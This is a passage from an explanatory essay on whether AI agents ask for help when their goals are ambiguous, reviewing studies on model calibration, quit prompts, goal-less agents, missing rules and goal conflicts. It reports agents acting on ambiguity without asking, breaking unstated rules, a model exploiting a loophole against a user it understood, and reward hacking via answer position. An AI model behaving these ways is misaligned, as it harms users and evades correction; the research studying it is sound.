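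Both approaches fail if no situation that distinguishes between the possible goals exists before deployment, or if nobody has decided what the agent should do in it. ACE can still work in that case, but its agent has to explore the new situation first, which is harmless for 50 levels of a video game but unacceptable for a surgical robot.

An agent that receives rewards in deployment could learn from its own mistakes, but it may learn too late to undo the damage. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent kept learning, and as it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could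 not recover.

Asking is therefore the only option left when an ambiguity first appears in deployment and a wrong guess would do lasting damage, unless the agent can safely do nothing. The coffee robot is in this situation when it encounters its first vase, if stopping would leave the job undone. If the robot remembered the mentor's answer, it would not have to ask about the second vase, but it would still have to recognize the first one as a reason to ask.

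## Evidence from language-model agents

Many AI agents now in use are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a bank's software. Unlike a CoinRun agent, they receive their goal in writing and can ask about it in plain words. But they often proceed without asking when the goal is unclear, even when their own output mentions the ambiguity.

### Answer probabilities as a sign of error

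A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), much as a CoinRun policy gives one to every action. The highest action probability was one of the two best signals in the 2026 CoinRun experiment. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested whether a language model's highest token probability can reveal its mistakes. They gave 15 chat models about 21,000 questions from five multiple-choice datasets and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose.

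The probabilities were badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Most of the chat models gave probabilities above 0.95 even when only 60% of their answers were correct, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. If one correct and one wrong answer from GPT-4o are picked at random, the correct one has the higher probability about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure was only 52.5% for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, and it generally rose with accuracy.

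Both results can hold because calibration depends on the values of the probabilities, while telling correct answers from wrong ones depends only on how the probabilities are ranked. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong. It is overconfident, but a threshold of 0.85 still separates the correct answers from the wrong ones.

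A designer can't find that threshold from the probabilities alone. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above two thirds, so a calibrated model could decline whenever its top probability was lower than that. But a model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to answers that are correct 60% of the time would answer anyway and lose an average of 0.2 points each time. Plaut and colleagues therefore chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. With this scoring, declining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, but raised the score of the more accurate GPT-4o only from 59.9 to 61.4.

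Ambiguous goals are harder because the known answers may also fit the proxy. In twenty labeled frames from standard CoinRun levels, running right would be labeled correct every time. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of this problem, in which the correct answer to every training question is A and the model learns to choose answers by position. Such a model would presumably give A a high probability whether or not A was correct, so its confidence could no longer be used to detect its errors.

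### Telling an agent when to quit

Agents that use tools make many decisions in a row, and some of their mistakes are irreversible. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written instruction is enough to make such agents stop before they make one. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, including bank accounts, smart locks and medical records, and by design creates difficult situations. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

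The team ran 12 models with three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. The "specified quit" prompt told it it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm or needed more information about what it should do. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with the baseline prompt sent the money to the first address. With "simple quit", it noted the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. Only with "specified quit" did it stop and ask which address to use.

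Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, "specified quit" raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while "simple quit" raised safety by only 0.17. The effect of "specified quit" varied widely between models:

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, specified quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, specified quit | Tasks quit |
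|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because it was already low. With the baseline prompt, the 12 models averaged 1.0, which on this scale means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. The scoring also seems to give credit for quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet finished at most 28% of its tasks under "specified quit", so even perfect scores on those would have added only 0.83 to its average. The rest of its 1.03 average must have come from tasks it quit, presumably because it explained why, though a user who needed the task done might rate those lower.

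The safety scores alone don't show that agents quit the right tasks. An agent that never uses a tool can't do damage with it, so quitting at random would also raise safety. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of tasks before using any tools, its safety score would have been about 2.45, higher than the 2.22 it achieved. Random quitting would also have cut its helpfulness to about 0.3, plus any credit for explanations, so its actual helpfulness is better evidence than its safety score that it chose well. Bonagiri and colleagues did not report a random baseline, though random baselines were hard to beat in CoinRun.

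They also did not test a prompt that tells the agent to be careful without offering the option to quit. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that without this control it is unclear whether quitting itself made the agents safer. He planned to add it, but no published version seems to include it. The results suggest that quitting does not fully explain the improvement. With "simple quit", the safety score of Qwen 3 8B rose by 0.33, although it quit fewer than 3% of tasks. Even if each quit had turned a score of 0 into a 3, quitting would account for only 0.08 of that rise. The rest may come from more careful behavior on the other tasks or from chance, since each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

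### Acting without a goal

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* by removing the goal. They took situations from partly completed tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see what had happened so far, and its instructions allowed it to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of five models tested, asked a question in 63.3% of its responses in a science simulation, 18.7% in a simulated household and 5.4% in a simulated online shop. In its other responses, it acted without a task description.

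Models generally acted more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose between objects or destinations. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf tends to put the book on the shelf, even if the user wanted it on the desk. The CoinRun agents had a similar problem, because an agent can be confident about its next action without evidence that it serves the intended goal.

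Training on demonstrations may make this worse. A model can predict the recorded actions equally well by checking what the task requires or by continuing a familiar sequence. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on demonstrations and then gave them new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models that had trained longer repeated that action more often. One model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

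The team reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that applies when changing the task description affects the model's predictions less than it did before training. For Qwen3-8B, average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Like varying the coin's position, the penalty puts the missing information into training, so the agent doesn't have to ask for it.

### Missing goals and missing rules

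In ordinary use, an instruction is more likely to be incomplete than absent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the rules ambiguous or left them out. They tested five models, each with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and its use of tools. The table shows the results for complete instructions and for those with something left out, with 2,880 runs behind each row:

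| What the instructions leave out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered requests (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is the closest match to the coffee robot and the vase. The agents completed the task as well as they did with complete instructions, but almost always broke a rule that nobody had told them about. This is a harsh test, because they could comply only by asking or by happening to avoid the forbidden action. But an agent faces the same situation when its designer forgets to mention a rule.

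Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run that contained a request, they substituted the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This assumes that one reply restores everything that was missing. Agents with complete instructions succeeded in 76.5% of runs, so the estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points when rules were missing implies that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs. The same calculation implies that they asked in about a third of runs with a missing goal.

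The agents asked for help mainly when they were stuck, like the CoinRun agents at the wall, and rarely when they could competently do the wrong thing. This is because a missing goal can leave an agent with nothing to work toward, while an agent that is missing a rule can keep working.

How often agents asked for help depended more on the harness than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

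Training can also improve the questions an agent asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about programming tasks matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The model asked a simulated user all its questions before starting work, so it didn't face the harder problem of noticing an ambiguity halfway through.

In everyday use, the programming agent Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study by Anthropic. A count of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked them before making important decisions.

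### Would an agent with a different goal ask?

So far, the agents that failed to ask for help had no apparent reason to avoid asking. A common objection to the approach is that an agent already pursuing a different goal would have a reason.

Suppose an agent reaches a coin on a platform and considers "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" equally likely to be what its designer wants. If its aim is to do what the designer wants, and success is worth 10 points, it gets an average of 5 by guessing and 10 by asking. Asking therefore gains it 5 points, minus the penalty for the request. If it were 95% sure of one goal, asking would gain it only 0.5 points before the penalty.

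Suppose the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end. It gets 10 points if it keeps running, and none if the mentor takes over and ends the level at the coin. It gives up those 10 points by asking, even if it knows the designer wanted the coin.

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) created a conflict of this kind by telling models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some". When asked separately what the user wanted, Llama 3.1 70B always answered correctly that it was more than one, yet it gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Several other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more. The experiment shows that a model can recognize an ambiguity and use it against the person who could resolve it. It doesn't show that training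 produces conflicting goals, because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal themselves.

In response to the objection, Plaut proposes training the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it benefits from asking for help, like the first agent in the example. This training can continue after deployment, but it is not meant to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

This reply does not explain how to create that uncertainty in a neural network. Plaut's concrete example is his theoretical algorithm, which needs a set of weighted candidate policies and exact distances between situations. Neither PPO nor ordinary language-model training provides these. The order of training also matters. In the CoinRun experiments, the base agent finished training before it could ask for help, so it may already have learned to pursue the proxy.

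Training an agent to ask could also go wrong in the same way as training it to get the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that even if every training label is correct, an agent may learn to give the answers its human engineer would give instead of the correct ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded for asking at the right moments might learn to ask whenever its goal is unclear, or it might learn to ask only in the kinds of situations its trainers thought to check. The two policies would earn the same reward in training and differ only in situations the trainers did not anticipate, which is where the designer most needs the agent to ask.
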